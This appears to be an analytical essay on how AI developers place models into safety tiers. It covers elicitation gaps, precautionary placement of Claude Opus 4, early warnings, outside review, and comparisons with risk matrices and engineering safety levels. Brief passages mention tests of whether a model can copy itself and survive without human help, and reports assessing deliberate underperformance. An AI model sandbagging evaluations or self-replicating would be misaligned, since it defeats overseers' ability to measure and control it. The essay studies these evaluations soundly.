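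That calculation assumes that the testers elicited the model's full capability. If they expect better prompts and tools to add 5 points, their best estimate of its capability rises to 47, which is 0.6 standard errors below the threshold. The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is then about 27%, so it moves to the higher tier. If the 5-point gain is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability rises to about 34%.

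The prior can matter too. If evaluators had expected a score of about 55 from the trend in earlier models, with a standard deviation of 10, then even with no elicitation gap, the original result of 42 would leave an 11% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, which is just over the cut-off.

Nobody can measure precisely how bad a hypothetical catastrophe would be, but a decision may not require it. With the 5-point elicitation gap, the model should move up if under-protecting is more than about 2.6 times as bad as over-protecting. Without the gap, that threshold rises to about 17 times. People who disagree about whether the right ratio is 5 or 15 would still agree on the placement in both cases.

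By the same comparison, if a developer starts with a flat prior and waits until it is 95% sure of danger before adding safeguards, it is acting as if over-protecting were 19 times worse than under-protecting. If it instead requires 95% confidence in safety before leaving them off, the ratio is reversed. For a scheme meant to prevent mass deaths, the first standard is hard to defend unless the safeguards are extremely burdensome.

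The formula also gives an upper limit on the value of further testing. In the example without an elicitation gap, leaving the model in the lower tier has an expected loss of 0.055 × 9, or about half the loss from needless safeguards. Even a perfect test would be worth at most that much, and a real one less.

The formula assumes that each type of mistake always does the same amount of harm, but the harm from under-protecting probably depends on how far the model is above the threshold and how long the mistake lasts. The formula also assumes that the stronger safeguards work fully. If they prevent only half the harm, moving the model up a tier has only half the benefit, and the cut-off in the example rises from 10% to about 18%.

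### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for error by requiring a model to score a fixed distance below the threshold to stay in the lower tier. With a threshold of 50, a 10% cut-off and a standard error of 5, the model would have to score below 43.6, a margin of 6.4 points. Allowing for a 5-point elicitation gap widens the margin to 11.4 points. A margin is easier to apply than a new probability calculation for every model, but it can become too small if the test gets noisier or elicitation improves.

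Anthropic's policy of September 2023 combined a safety margin with a testing schedule, both measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as additional computing power. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute that would bring a model to the level of real concern. In the worst case, a model would narrowly miss triggering a test and then grow fourfold before the next one, leaving a margin of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. New agent software worth more than a 1.5-fold increase in training compute would exceed that margin.

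Anthropic also had to convert the margin into test results. In its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the alarm if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic chose the 50% mark to provide the margin, but whether that mark was sixfold below the danger level depended on how quickly scores rise as models grow, which nobody could predict well. Anthropic abandoned the sixfold figure in October 2024 because of this difficulty.

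Anthropic was supposed to pause training when a model triggered a test, unless the next level's protections were ready. It would then investigate whether the model was close to the danger level or the test had been too cautious. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests, update its policy and continue training. Developers need a procedure like this because an overly sensitive test would otherwise stop the training of harmless models indefinitely. But it also lets a developer under pressure dismiss a valid warning by calling the test too cautious.

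### Early warning levels

An early warning is a level set below a tier's threshold. Reaching it triggers further investigation but does not decide the tier. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "alert thresholds" meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards.

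Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card appeared in February 2026, reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, describes this in *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* as a sign that the model has greater cyberattack ability than its predecessor. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk.

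An early warning works only if models take long enough to get from the warning mark to the threshold. If a capability rises by 3 points a month and the developer tests every four months, the mark has to be at least 12 points below the threshold. If that rate doubles, the mark has to be at least 24 points below, or the developer has to test every two months. Google DeepMind plans to test more often or move its alert thresholds when progress makes the gap too small. A sudden jump could still carry a model past both the mark and the threshold between tests.

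Google DeepMind can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when expert assessments or other tests show that the threshold was set too low. But if the company relies on little more than an impression that the model is safe, it removes the warning that was supposed to make it examine the model more closely. The framework acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

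An early-warning test can also stop being useful once models pass it easily. In May 2025, Anthropic considered a model's failure to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours enough to rule out both of its AI research thresholds. By the time METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the test could no longer settle much, and Anthropic needed direct evidence about the thresholds themselves.

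### Provisional placement and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections without having determined that the model needed them. It had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the main tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed the protections. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that in such a case "we want to bias towards caution".

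Anthropic could act quickly because it had begun building stronger protections when it released Sonnet 3.7. It judged that the model did not need them but that its successors might. The new protections included classifiers (separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who found ways around them, and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, so that stealing the model's very large file of weights would take longer.

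These protections were a small burden compared with the harm they were meant to prevent. Anthropic reported that the classifiers added only moderate computing costs. It aimed them narrowly at long, detailed help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up, although they would still block some legitimate questions. When C_over is this low, the cost rule favours moving a model up a tier even if there is only a fairly small chance that it has crossed the threshold.

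Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet that month. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that handle a model's weights. It reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen if people found a way around the safeguards than if someone stole the model. The argument is plausible, but the timing shows that a developer can make precaution easier by changing what the higher tier requires.

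Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. By July 2026, its policy was instead to maintain or improve them. A provisional placement can easily become permanent because once the safeguards are running, the developer has little reason to pay for the tests that would justify removing them. This does little harm if the safeguards are a light burden, but if they block useful medical research or slow a company's work, users and staff may have to put up with them for years because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting them.

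A provisional placement also requires safeguards that the developer can switch on. If the full safeguards were not ready, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers, sending questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or storing the weights on an isolated network. If substitutes were not enough, the policy required Anthropic to withdraw the model, or to delete the weights if they were not secure. A company would probably be much slower to take either step after an ambiguous test.

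### Outside review

The developer pays most of the cost of needless safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model. If the true cut-off is a 10% chance of danger but a developer counts only a tenth of the harm from too few safeguards, its own cut-off rises to about 53%. Even if it applied the formula honestly, it could leave a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous in the lower tier. Outside review is meant to correct for this.

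Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review at least when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete version, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review.

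This trigger has a weakness, because a model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. If Anthropic cannot tell whether a model has crossed it, review is not mandatory, even though an independent opinion would be most useful then. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's November announcement triggers a review, since the announcement concerned the company's overall pace of progress and the trigger refers to a model. METR's reviews of earlier models show that Anthropic sometimes seeks outside opinions before it has to.

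Reviewers can find weak arguments and disagree in public, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. Reviewers also cannot supply missing evidence. METR saw what Anthropic redacted and still could not say with confidence whether progress had doubled. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, says that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

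### What result would change the decision

A reviewer can check a placement more easily if the developer has said what result would have led to a different one. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had mostly not done this. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why this fell short of the threshold. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic gave marks for many tests but mostly did not explain what the marks meant or which tests it based its decision on.

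In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Without a stated cut-off, readers could not tell whether this nearly fivefold increase had brought the model any closer to a higher tier.

Developers have since published more. The cyberattack assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on threat models, elicitation and outside testing, and the assessment of weapons risks has a section on deliberate underperformance. Anthropic publishes numerical marks for many tests and explains why some count for little. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed into a higher tier.

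The central criticism still applies because people decide the tier from all the evidence together, and the companies seldom say what combination of evidence would change their minds. In November 2026, Mowshowitz was still asking Anthropic what combination would do so for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's uncertainty about which tests will be decisive is a fair reason not to fix them years ahead, but the company could still state, just before a round of testing, which results would make it move the model to a higher tier.

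*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, one of the four parts assessed, was 17%. A company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would have scored only 39% on this part, lower than on any of the other three.

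Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the largest risk it is prepared to accept. A company that has not said how much risk it accepts has not said how much worse one mistake is than the other, which makes it hard to apply the rule that weighs the two mistakes against each other. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated tolerance would also let outsiders see when a company weakens its standards.

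The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company may do better or worse in practice. They also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. AI developers may reasonably score lower than industries that can estimate probabilities from decades of accident records. But even without such records, a company can say what level of risk it would refuse to accept.

### Combining the evidence in a Bayesian network

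The cost rule needs a probability, and the evidence for it may include test scores, expert opinions and reports of real attacks. Jackson and colleagues propose combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts affect which others. Each point has a table of probabilities, and when evidence about one fact arrives, the network recalculates the probabilities of the rest.

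A small network might have three variables: whether a model has crossed the threshold, whether the testers elicited its abilities well, and whether the model passed a test. Suppose the evaluators initially put the chance that it has crossed at 30% and the chance that elicitation was good at 70%. A model that has crossed would pass 90% of the time with good elicitation but only 30% with poor elicitation. A model that has not crossed would pass 10% of the time either way.

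What evaluators learn about a test can change a model's tier even when its score stays the same. Suppose the probability that a model has crossed the threshold for the higher tier is 30%, and the cut-off for moving it up is 10%. If the model fails the test, the probability falls to about 12%, so the model still moves up. If an outside team then establishes that the elicitation was good, the probability falls to 4.5%, and the model can stay in the lower tier. If the team finds that the elicitation was poor, the probability rises to 25%, and the model still moves up.

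The network also prevents evaluators from counting the same evidence twice. If the model fails a second test with the same software, treating the two failures as unrelated would reduce the probability to about 4%. But poor software would affect both tests, so a network that includes this connection gives about 7.5%.

Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. They consider how AI affects the realism of the messages, how well attackers can tailor them to each victim, how much of the work attackers can automate and how many messages they can send. They also include AI tools that help defenders, because better defences could offset some of the harm from a more capable model. A capability test alone would miss these tools.

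Phishing is a favourable case because it happens constantly and leaves data. For a novel biological weapon, experts would have to guess many of the probabilities, and the final figure could look more exact than the guesses behind it. Leaving a connection out of the network can also make the answer badly wrong. A network would still help by showing which guesses mattered. In the three-fact example, the evaluators could see that their most useful next step was to check the elicitation.

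### Whether precaution moves the dispute

Anthropic settled the practical question of whether Opus 4 needed stronger protections by treating it as higher-tier, but this made the next boundary more important. Its 2025 policy required the company to confirm that any model it moved up did not also need the next level of protection, and it reported that it had ruled this out for Opus 4. Evaluators must now decide whether later models can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, which their tests measure less well than whether a model can help a novice.

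Safeguards at the next boundary can cost much more. For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A developer that put every model with unclear results in the higher tier at this boundary might fall behind competitors that did not.

Under the cost rule, more expensive safeguards justify less precaution only if their cost grows by a larger factor than the harm from under-protecting. Suppose that at the lower boundary the cost of needless safeguards (C_over) is 1 and the harm from under-protecting (C_under) is 9, which gives a cut-off of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If needless safeguards cost five times as much at the upper boundary and the harm is twice as large, the cut-off rises to 5 / (5 + 18), or about 22%. If the harm is ten times as large, the cut-off falls to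 about 5%. Weapons at Anthropic's higher threshold could cause damage at least as bad as COVID-19, so the case for precaution may be stronger there even though the safeguards are more expensive.

OpenAI tightened controls on the original Astra while it still could not rule out Critical capability, and accepted idle research jobs and a large computing overhead as a result. This shows that a company can act on an uncertain result even when the precautions disrupt its work. But the uncertainty lasted less than a month before stronger evidence settled the rating, and a biological result could remain ambiguous for much longer.

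Anthropic has also reduced what it plans to do when a model crosses its higher weapons threshold. In 2025 it expected such a model to need a new and stronger set of protections, but it now plans mainly to extend the current ones to more uses. The company therefore has less reason to avoid admitting that a model has crossed the threshold, which should make its judgement more honest, but the admission also does less to protect the public.

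In 2025, Anthropic moved Opus 4 up a tier because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. In 2026, it left Claude Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold "with some uncertainty". Mythos 5.1 may have been less likely to have crossed its threshold, or Anthropic may have been willing to accept a greater chance that it had. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart if Anthropic published, for each decision, its estimate of the probability that the model had crossed the threshold and the probability at which it would move the model up.

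## Whether ladders of several tiers claim more precision than the tests have

A developer that announces four tiers implies that it can place a model correctly relative to three boundaries. In biology and automated research, developers have struggled to do this for even one boundary. Each extra threshold adds another range of capability where tests can't settle which side a model is on, so a ladder with enough tiers would leave most models without a settled place. The tier names would sound like measurements even though they mostly reflected people's judgement. Anthropic, which published the first scheme of this kind, has since given up most of its own ladder.

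### Why Anthropic gave up its ladder

Anthropic's original policy described the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail and left the fourth and above largely undefined. Anthropic also committed to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in March 2025 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

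This remark is about how dangerous abilities develop, not how well tests measure them, so it supports the charge less than it seems to. A model may become good at AI research long before it becomes good at designing weapons, so a single level cannot describe both. OpenAI avoids this problem by rating each category separately. In the same update, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold and split its AI research threshold in two, so it evidently still found finer divisions within a category useful.

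Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy by saying that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, which left it without a strong case for either low or high risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls this the "grey zone". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after tightening its safeguards.

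Anthropic protected its own models without resolving the ambiguity. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and a developer has a weaker case for action if it is unsure whether it has crossed one.

Anthropic said it also made the rewrite because governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety rules, and because the higher levels called for safeguards that a company might be unable to provide alone. RAND, for example, had described its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its upper levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

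Only the first of these reasons concerns the precision of tests, although imprecision made the demands of the upper levels a bigger problem. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short, but did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. Such pressure has more influence when the tests leave a wide range of cases undecided, because a company can then defend either answer.

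For future capabilities, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead of following a fixed list of controls, which it calls "overly rigid". This makes it easier to adapt safeguards to new evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the argument is strong enough, and some cases will be unclear, as they are with tiers.

The rewrite also removed a lower step by merging Anthropic's two AI research thresholds into one, as GovAI notes. The lower threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic no longer makes that commitment, but it suggests in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements,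 which would restore part of the ladder.

### How errors add up

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how much extra thresholds matter. Suppose that models' true capabilities are spread evenly over a 100-point scale, and that a test measures them with a standard error of 5 points. A model 2 points above a threshold then has a 34% chance of scoring below it, while a model 10 points above has only a 2% chance. Averaging over the whole scale gives

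share misplaced ≈ 0.80 × k × standard error ÷ length of scale

where k is the number of thresholds and 0.80 is the average size of a random error, measured in standard errors. The formula works if the thresholds are far enough apart that one error rarely crosses two of them.

| Thresholds | Misplaced by random error | Undecided share of the scale | Misplaced if the test reads 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
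| 1 | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 12% | 49% | 30% |

The undecided share is the proportion of scores within about 8 points of a threshold. If a developer's models improved steadily across the scale, the developer would be unsure of their tier about a sixth of the time with one threshold and half the time with three.

The last column assumes that poor elicitation lowers every score by 10 points and that scores have no random error. Every model whose true capability is less than 10 points above a threshold then goes into a tier that is too low, and no model goes into one that is too high.

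Researchers have found a similar pattern in school tests. *Examining Guidelines for Developing Accurate Proficiency Level Scores* (Ercikan, 2006) summarises simulations in which placement accuracy fell by about 10% on average with one extra level and 20% with two. To place 90% of pupils correctly, a test needed a reliability of about 0.85 with two levels and at least 0.95 with three. With four levels, 90% accuracy was highly unlikely.

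The test in the illustration is very good by this standard, with a reliability of 0.97. The provincial tests that Ercikan studied in British Columbia had reliabilities between 0.84 and 0.88 and placed an estimated 75% to 84% of pupils in the right level out of three. With a reliability of 0.86, the test in the illustration would misplace about 9% of models if there were one threshold and more than a quarter if there were three.

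Testing organisations sometimes publish estimates of how accurately their tests sort people into levels. Ofqual's *Classification Accuracy in Results from Key Stage 2 National Curriculum Tests* (2011), a report by England's exam regulator, recommends classification accuracy as the measure of reliability when results are reported as levels or grades. *The Accuracy of Students' Novice, Apprentice, Proficient, and Distinguished Classifications* (Mulolli, Fan and Dickinson, 2025) examines how accurately Kentucky's school tests place students in four levels. An AI developer could likewise estimate how often its tests would put models in the wrong tier at various distances from each threshold.

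### Smaller steps make smaller mistakes

The percentages in the table give every misplacement equal weight, as do the measures Ercikan used. But a model placed one tier too low on a four-tier ladder may lack only some of the safeguards it needs, while a model wrongly placed below a single threshold lacks them all.

Suppose the difference between the weakest and strongest safeguards is 12 units. If one threshold misplaces 4% of models and each error loses 12 units, the average loss is 0.48 units per model. If three thresholds divide the same difference into equal steps, 12% of models are misplaced, but each error loses only 4 units, so the average loss is still 0.48. In general, k thresholds produce k times as many errors as one threshold, each 1/k as large, so the number of tiers doesn't change the average loss.

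The same is true of poor elicitation. If it lowers the score by 10 points, the average loss is 1.2 units whether there is one threshold or three. This is 2.5 times the loss from random error, so a developer with this problem would gain more from better elicitation than from merging its tiers.

A ladder of several tiers can even match safeguards to models better than a single threshold does, because the safeguards for a broad tier suit many of its models poorly. Suppose the ideal strength of safeguards rises smoothly from 0 to 100 with capability, and each tier's safeguards suit a model in the middle of that tier. With two tiers and a perfect test, safeguards are on average 12.5 points too strong or too weak. With four tiers, the average mismatch is 6.25 points. If the test has random error with a standard error of 5 points, these averages rise to 12.75 and 7.0. The extra misplacements therefore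 add much less mismatch than the narrower tiers remove, at least where danger increases smoothly with capability.

### When more tiers do cost more

The reply fails if each uncertain result adds a fixed loss. An uncertain result may lead to expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or weeks of argument, and these may take as much work at a minor boundary as at a major one. If each uncertain result adds 1 unit of loss, the average total loss is 0.64 units with one threshold and 0.97 with three.

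Unequal steps do not change the result by themselves. If the three steps are worth 1, 1 and 10 units, the average loss is still 4% of 12. But the loss increases if the test is weakest at the largest step. With a standard error of 15 at that threshold, the test would misplace about 12% of models there, and the total loss would rise to about 1.3 units, compared with 0.48 for a single threshold where the test worked well. In biology, the largest step may also be the one where tests are weakest, because developers' tests are weakest at the boundary for new weapons, which could cause the most harm.

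Minor steps can also take testing effort away from a step that matters far more. If a developer has to divide a fixed number of trials equally among three thresholds, the standard error at each rises from 5 to about 8.7. A step worth 10 units would then lose an average of 0.69 units, compared with 0.40 if it had all the trials. The developer should test the major boundary thoroughly and either drop the minor ones or accept rough answers for them.

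The number of tiers is therefore a poor measure of the precision a scheme requires. OpenAI has only two thresholds in each category, but confusing High with Critical would have greater consequences than confusing Anthropic's two weapons tiers, so OpenAI needs to tell its tiers apart more reliably.

### What a single trigger would solve

A scheme with a single trigger would have fewer disputes over its lifetime, but its one boundary would be just as hard to judge. Anthropic's uncertainty in biology arose at the lower weapons threshold, and removing the higher one would not have helped the company decide whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower one. If all the safeguards had depended on that one decision, a mistake would also have had larger consequences.

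Deciding where to put the trigger would also be hard. Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent significant risk, but late enough that advocacy for global action could realistically succeed. The evidence that justifies precautions at one company may come years before evidence that persuades governments. A low trigger would impose the strongest safeguards on models that hardly need them, and a high one would leave some dangerous models without them.

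One solution is a two-step ladder, with a low threshold for moderate safeguards and a higher one for more drastic action. Google DeepMind's tracked levels, which sit below its critical levels, serve a similar purpose to the lower threshold. The tests would not need to be equally precise at both thresholds. The developer could adopt moderate safeguards on weak evidence because they are not too burdensome, but it would need evidence strong enough to convince outsiders before taking more drastic action.

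### Tiers as planning targets

Tiers can also help a company prepare before anyone knows which tier a model belongs in. Anthropic's third safety level required it to make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, this took work from many departments with different priorities, including the teams that ran production systems, handled customer complaints and dealt with partner companies. The public target gave them a common goal and led researchers to prioritise the classifiers that Anthropic later used.

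The fourth level did not have this effect. Karnofsky understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without pausing development or doing something similarly disruptive. Better capability tests would not have made the level easier to reach. Staff found the goals daunting and abstract, and Karnofsky concluded that a good target is ambitious but achievable.

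Vague wording can also weaken a target. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the third level's security standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to model weights. Karnofsky also remains unsure whether the protection against weapons misuse was worth all the effort put into it. This is one account, from an insider who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, but it is reasonable evidence that a tier can change what a company does before the company can measure which models belong in it.

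### What is wrong with risk matrices

Risk analysts have argued for years about a similar tool, the risk matrix, a table that rates hazards by likelihood and severity and gives each combination a priority such as "low" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

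One reason is range compression, which means giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes. OpenAI's Critical tier for cyberattack, for example, contains both Astra models and would also contain a model many times more capable than either. Broad categories cause this problem, and merging tiers would make it worse.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose any probability above 10% counts as high and any death toll above 100 counts as severe. A hazard with a 9% chance of killing 90 people has an expected toll of 8.1 deaths but gets the lowest rating on both scales. It therefore ranks below a hazard with an 11% chance of killing ten people, which has an expected toll of 1.1.

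Cox found that risk matrices can lead to decisions worse than random ones when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. Weapons attacks may follow this pattern, since many more people could attempt to use a known weapon than could develop a new one, while a new one could do far more damage. AI tiers do not normally come from multiplying two ratings, so this error does not apply to them directly. But it is a reason not to assume that a higher tier always means a larger total risk, and not to divide a safety budget by tier alone.

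Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems and proposes replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Jackson and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI cyberattack risks. Numbers would avoid range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating, but many of them would still be guesses. Publishing a probability range for each threshold along with the tier would preserve more of the evidence than the tier's name alone.

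### What supports the grades in engineering

Engineers also use graded levels for safety equipment, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each covering a tenfold range of failure rates. A SIL 2 system that operates only when needed should fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands, and a SIL 3 system between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000.

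These levels begin as requirements. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* explains that engineers first assess the harm a failure could cause, then choose a level, and then use the development methods that level requires. They can therefore plan with the levels before they have a finished system to test. An AI developer, by contrast, usually has to measure a model's capability before assigning a tier, although the developer can prepare the safeguards earlier.

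It is much less certain that the finished system meets its level. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, considered a system whose most likely failure rate was 3 in 1,000, near the middle of the SIL 2 range. The true rate could be much higher than that but not much lower, so greater doubt raises the average failure rate. In their model, once confidence that the system meets SIL 2 falls below about 67%, the average is in the worse SIL 1 range.

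Twelve experts also judged a real case study. Three had serious doubts and estimated that the system had a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2 or better, yet their average estimate of its failure rate was 1 in 100, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

Even strong confidence that a system meets a safety level guarantees little about its chance of failure. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system meets SIL 3 and says nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails and a 99% chance that it fails once in 1,000 demands. The overall chance of failure on a given demand is then about 1.1%, which is in the SIL 1 range, two levels lower.

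The same reasoning applies to AI tiers if harm rises steeply from one to the next. If each tier is ten times as dangerous as the one below, a 10% chance that a model belongs one tier higher nearly doubles its expected harm. Safety assessors often respond to such doubts by claiming one level less than the evidence supports. For the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, assessors weakened the reliability claim by a factor of ten because they had doubts about how the software was developed. Anthropic followed the same logic in its precautionary treatment of Opus 4.

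The data behind the SIL grades are also thinner than their numerical definitions suggest. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, found "no technical basis" for linking the recommended software methods to the failure rates. In one example, developers used a SIL 1 process to write a 200,000-line program. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, but Bishop's worst-case estimate for the program was only 1,440 to 2,880 hours. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and even an optimistic reading of the results gave about 14,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system still met its actual safety requirements because other protections limited the effects of a failure.

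Railways have a much longer record. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) reports that the link between SIL 4 methods and very low failure rates began as expert opinion, because operating experience was too limited to check it. Short later estimated that a sample of signalling and train-control equipment had run for about 710 million hours without causing an accident. With 95% confidence, this rules out an accident rate above about one per 240 million hours.

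But SIL 4 limits unsafe failures to at most one per 100 million hours. Most of these failures may never cause an accident, and Short found almost no published data on them. If one in ten caused an accident, the record would rule out only unsafe failure rates above about one per 24 million hours, which is within the SIL 3 range. Decades of safe operation are therefore good evidence that the equipment is safe, but weaker evidence that it meets SIL 4 rather than SIL 3. The railway software standard also prescribes the same measures for both levels, so the distinction doesn't affect how the software is developed.

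Engineers have kept their levels despite these gaps, but Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, complains that standards derive them in different ways and that none explains them satisfactorily, so people often use them inconsistently. AI developers have less to work with, because their tiers have no common unit like failures per hour and new models replace old ones within months, before any can build up a record like that of railway signalling.
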